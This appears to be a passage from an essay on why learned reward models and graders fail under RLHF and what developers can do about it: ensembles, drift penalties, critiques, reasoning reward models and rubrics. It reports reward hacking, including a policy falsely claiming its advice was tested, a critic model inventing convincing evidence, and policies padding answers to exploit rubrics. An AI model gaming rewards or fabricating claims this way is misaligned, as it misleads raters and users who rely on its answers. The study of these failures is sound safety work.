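Cases can differ in ways other than difficulty, and the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that difficulty has no accepted rigorous definition. Difficulty also depends on the learner. Kordi and colleagues found that problems with more reasoning steps were harder for models in one mathematics dataset (a correlation of 0.49) but not in another (−0.08). Cases that are representative for a schoolchild may therefore not be for a language model. The method also needs correct answers to the target questions, which nobody has for the cases where people most want help.

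*Generalization Analogies* (2023) suggests studying changes where the right answers are known to predict what will happen where they aren't. It tests reward models on 69 differences between training and target cases. The models handled extreme differences remarkably well, but in some carefully chosen examples they scored text that resembled the internet higher than text that followed the instructions. The most obvious differences are therefore not always the most harmful, and a measure that counts every difference equally will predict failures badly.

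Developers can also train two evaluators on the same feedback, starting from different language models, and compare their verdicts on the target cases. If the evaluators disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error is at least 10%. Either the training cases left open something that matters for the target cases, or at least one evaluator failed to learn what they taught. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, because both evaluators could make the same mistake, just as two agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels could both run past the coin.

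For moral intuition, researchers would have to record people's experience, such as their histories of violence, before asking for their judgments. They could then learn whether experience explains an aversion, but not whether the aversion is mistaken about an unusual case, because people disagree about which features of the case matter.

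## What can be done when the training cannot be trusted?

Collecting more comparisons can improve an unreliable reward model when its errors come from chance, because raters' random mistakes average out. But if the cases were unrepresentative or the feedback was misaligned, more comparisons from the same source do little to fix the problem.

In the earlier example about getting wine out of wool, the reward model overrates the one answer in a thousand that gives bad advice and falsely claims it was tested. Only pairs in which one answer makes this claim and the other doesn't can correct the mistake. If developers draw both answers from the original language model, about 0.2% of pairs qualify, so they need about 50,000 pairs to get 100 useful ones. If the raters believe the claim, those 100 pairs reinforce the mistake.

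### Collecting comparisons on current outputs

Developers can find useful pairs much faster in the outputs of the policy they are training. Once the policy makes the false claim in half of its answers, half of all pairs contain exactly one answer that makes it, so 200 pairs provide 100 useful ones. Raters compare these outputs, and developers retrain the reward model before they continue training the policy.

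This repair is temporary, because further training makes other overrated answers more common and the raters have to start again. To save money, developers could ask raters only about pairs of answers on which several reward models disagree. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an earlier study by Gleave and Irving in which this method did no better than choosing pairs at random.

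### Limiting how far the policy moves

An easier option is to increase β, the weight of the penalty for drift, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Suppose answers with the false claim score 3 points more than all others. If β is 0.5, the odds of the claim rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 403, and the best policy under the penalty makes the claim 29% of the time. Doubling β to 1 reduces this to 2%.

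But the larger penalty would hold the rare high-scoring answers down to 2% even if they really were 3 points better than the rest, because it depends on how probable an answer is and not on whether its score is right. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, similarly note that the penalty does not directly address the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move when they can be confident of an improvement. Staying near the starting model may not even keep the policy near the cases the reward model was trained on, since raters often compared outputs from a different model. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports a proof that many methods of limiting drift still allow overoptimisation when the policy learns from a fixed dataset.

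### Using several reward models

Developers can also combine the scores of an ensemble of several reward models, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models score the answer with the false claim 4, 1 and 1, and all three score a sound answer 1.5. Only one model scores the answer with the false claim higher, but that answer still has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5.

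*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, which is 1 for the false claim and 1.5 for the sound answer. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = average − λ × variance

The variance of 4, 1 and 1 is 2, so if λ is 0.5, the false claim scores 1 and loses again. But if all three reward models wrongly score the claim 4, it wins under every rule.

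To investigate how often reward models make the same mistakes, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random starting values and their sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on preferences. For each task and model size, the resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

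These differences made ensembles useful. In one test, reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared them with the starting model's summaries. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the others, so these win rates may be too high. A separate language model also preferred the ensembles' results, but its judgments showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

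Even the more varied ensembles shared some mistakes. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extend a pattern in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the training cases, so their agreement there is misleading.

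Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much an ensemble gains. If J judges make errors of the same typical size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred to slightly less than two. In a test with real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

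Disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all make. If three judges all score an answer 4, its true quality may be 4, or it may be 1 with every judge 3 points too high. The scores are identical either way, so someone has to check the answer by other means. Afrin and Shihab could check answers on school mathematics problems, where a five-judge ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores reliably beat a plain average. The test used only 120 problems and a very weak language model, so it provides little evidence about larger systems.

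### Declining to judge

A reward model normally scores every output, however unfamiliar. Developers could instead send unfamiliar cases to people. In the earlier invented example, 40% of the pairs in use were unusual. Suppose a detector flags 70% of those and mistakenly flags 10% of the everyday ones. People then have to judge 34% of all pairs, and the reward model's error rate on the rest is 8.7%, compared with 14.4% if it judged every pair.

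The detector is hard to build. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which reward-model scores varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which could serve as a warning. In another experiment it describes, replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. But training will tend to push a policy toward errors that the detector misses, just as it pushes the policy toward errors in the reward model.

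People can sometimes decline to judge too. A philosopher can refuse to count her reaction to the footbridge case as evidence about a moral theory, but a bystander on a real footbridge has to choose, because doing nothing also has consequences.

### Helping raters find errors

If the feedback is at fault, developers have to change what raters know or who the raters are. In Lang and colleagues' example, the rater misjudged an installation because its log hid a failure. A complete log would correct her feedback without changing her values. The strict time limits in Wen and colleagues' experiment suggest that more time can also help. But Tappin and McKay found, when they studied party influence, that effort without information may achieve little.

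An AI system can provide some of that information by criticising an output before the rater judges it. For the laundry advice, it might point out that bleach damages wool, which the rater can check on the jumper's label. Checking a specific objection is easier than searching a long answer for an unknown mistake.

Critiques can also lead raters to reject good answers. Suppose raters working alone catch 60% of bad answers and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, while raters with critiques catch 80% but wrongly reject 25%. The critiques then raise the raters' error rate from 16% to 24% if 20% of the answers are bad, but lower it from 28% to 22% if 60% are bad. A controlled study should therefore give critiques to a random half of the raters, use answers whose errors the researchers already know, and count both the bad answers that raters miss and the good ones they reject.

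A critic rewarded whenever raters agree with it could learn to invent convincing evidence, as Wen and colleagues' reading model did. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding the critic for finding errors they planted, although these may not resemble the errors that policies make.

Critiques cannot help when a rater understands an answer but wants something different from what users want. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users would like comfort that appeals to their faith, but only 20% of its raters would. Recruiting raters who resemble the users would reverse the reward model's ranking, and the top-ranked answer would then suit 60% of users instead of 40%. The other 40% would still get an answer they like less, unless developers also changed how they combine preferences. Wider recruitment also would not remove a misconception that is common everywhere.

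### Reasoning from an explicit goal

All these remedies try to improve a learned evaluator or limit the damage it does. Greene suggests that people whose intuitions lack suitable training can rely on them less and choose according to an explicit goal and an explicit understanding of which actions are likely to achieve it. In his example, an angler going sport fishing for the first time may keep some old habits and suppress others, but her overall strategy comes from a plan.

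An explicit goal can make up for a fault in either the data or the trainers. An apprentice trained to catch heavy, marketable fish can change her behaviour as soon as a new employer explains that he wants to protect the large breeding fish, without months of new praise and blame. If she moves from the Caribbean to a frozen lake, where her instincts are no use, she can ask how fish behave under ice and plan accordingly.

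Planning takes more computation than following a feeling, and each step is a chance to make a mistake. If a plan has ten steps and she has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, she has about a 60% chance of getting them all right. On familiar waters, an intuition that is right 80% of the time would serve her better. Greene says even consequentialists should probably follow good moral habits most of the time, since constant calculation may itself have bad consequences.

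Greene has since accepted, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), that his theory "gets much right, but needs revision". The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that dilemmas like the footbridge do not set a fast process against a slow one. Greene finds this case compelling, but he still sees strong evidence, especially from patients with brain damage, that the emotional and rational responses come from distinct processes. So the remedy should not depend on speed. Someone who spends an hour defending her first reaction has not reasoned from a goal, while an experienced planner may quickly see that a habit no longer serves her goal.

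A goal can also be mistaken. If the angler wrongly believes that large fish are bad for the stock, careful planning will help her kill the fish she should protect. If two communities disagree about what their marriage law should achieve, making the goal explicit will clarify the disagreement but not resolve it.

### Reward models that reason in writing

The closest equivalent in machine learning is a reward model that writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that models that write an assessment of each step of a solution tend to handle unfamiliar cases better than models that only score the steps.

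Comparisons between individual reward models are less consistent. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a standard reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 95.1 on RewardBench but 70.9 on RM-Bench, the test designed to separate content from style. Models designed for reasoning did better on RM-Bench. But models that wrote a critique before scoring did not consistently outperform standard ones overall, and one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.3 across three tests, compared with 78.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The difference in size makes it hard to tell how much the reasoning contributed.

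*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two approaches. One model writes reasoning, and a standard reward model reads it before producing a score. This system had the best overall result in the comparison on unfamiliar test sets, with 82.8% accuracy on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness. It also did better than a model that reasoned and gave the verdict itself. The gains over a standard reward model were largest in mathematics, science and coding, and on prompts designed to mislead.

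These results suggest that written reasoning can reduce a reward model's reliance on surface features, but they do not show what happens when a policy trains against that reward model for a long time. The written reasons also may not be what determined the verdict. A reward model could learn to produce plausible arguments for whichever answer is longer.

### Rubrics

Developers can restrict a judge's reasoning by giving it a separate rubric for each prompt. An AI grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates the score:

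score = (weight of wanted features present + weight of unwanted features absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for the wool question gives 3 points for cold water, 2 for mild detergent and 1 for blotting the stain. An answer that recommends all three and then a soak in bleach scores 6/6, while a sound answer that leaves out blotting scores 5/6. The fault is easy to see, and the rubric's author can correct it by adding one line, which nobody could do with a standard reward model. With a 4-point criterion against recommending bleach, the bleach answer falls to 6/10 and the sound answer rises to 9/10.

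The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* favours rubrics. It argues that overoptimisation often occurs because a single score compresses too much information, and that separate criteria leave a policy fewer loopholes. But the rubric's author still acts as a trainer, and must know the relevant facts, such as that bleach damages wool. The grader that applies the rubric is also learned, so its training can be at fault too.

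In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two sources of error separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using an AI grader and a rubric for each question. A panel of three stronger AI models checked the grader's decisions but did not affect the training.

The researchers measured the graders' errors by looking at criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. During training with a weak grader, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met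 only one of two requirements or seemed to imply a required point without stating it.

To find faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

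The rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on whether a statement was true. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. After training, answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and because the panel consisted of AI models, it doesn't show which answers patients or doctors would prefer. Still, a better grader could not have made up for rubrics that mostly left out accuracy.

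Other researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy cannot rely on one template that satisfies a fixed list. This method cannot add a criterion that the rubric's writer forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in a rubric before training begins, which is possible because people and programs can read and edit the rubric.

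An explicit human goal has the same advantage and weakness. The angler can write her goal down and let her employer correct it, which she could not do with a feeling. But someone taught her what to value, and she learned from experience what her actions lead to. Explicit reasoning makes the influence of that training easier to find, but anyone who uses it to make a judgment has still been trained.

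### Diagnosing a doubtful verdict

Someone investigating a verdict that seems wrong can check Greene's two conditions in turn. They can first compare the case with the training cases, looking for a feature that matters now but rarely varied during training. They can then ask what the trainer had reason to reward, and whether the final judges would reward the same thing. Where possible, they can also change one suspicious feature of the case and see whether the verdict changes.

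A juror in the trial with the skilful prosecutor feels sure that the defendant is guilty. Her sense of who looks guilty comes from news reports, films and local gossip, and she has seldom found out whether a suspect really committed the crime, so she learned little from these training cases about telling guilty people from innocent ones. Her neighbours also approved when she was suspicious of the defendant's minority, and an unfair suspicion did them no harm. The court wants a verdict based on the evidence, and she wanted the same when she promised to ignore race.

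Both conditions fail, so the juror should give her feeling no weight. She can ask whether the same testimony would convince her if the defendant were white, but she may not be able to predict her own reaction. It is safer to ask, for each piece of evidence, how likely it would be if he were innocent. She should also ask to hear the unclear testimony again, because the prosecutor obscured some of the evidence and even careful reasoning could go wrong if it starts from a misleading account.

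Suppose an AI grader using a rubric scores a two-page medical answer with a false statement above a short, accurate one. Developers can check whether the rubric's author had seen answers this long. An author who had worked only from short answers may not have thought to include criteria for padding and stray errors. The patient needs advice she can safely follow, so developers can then check whether the rubric rewards that or gives nearly all its points for mentioning topics.

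The developers can locate the fault by correcting the false statement and grading the answer again. If the score stays the same and the rubric has no criterion for accuracy, the rubric's author needs to add one. If the rubric has such a criterion and the grader missed the error, the developers need a better grader or a doctor to check the claims. In either case, they should have doctors compare some of the policy's current answers without the rubric, because its author may have left out something else.
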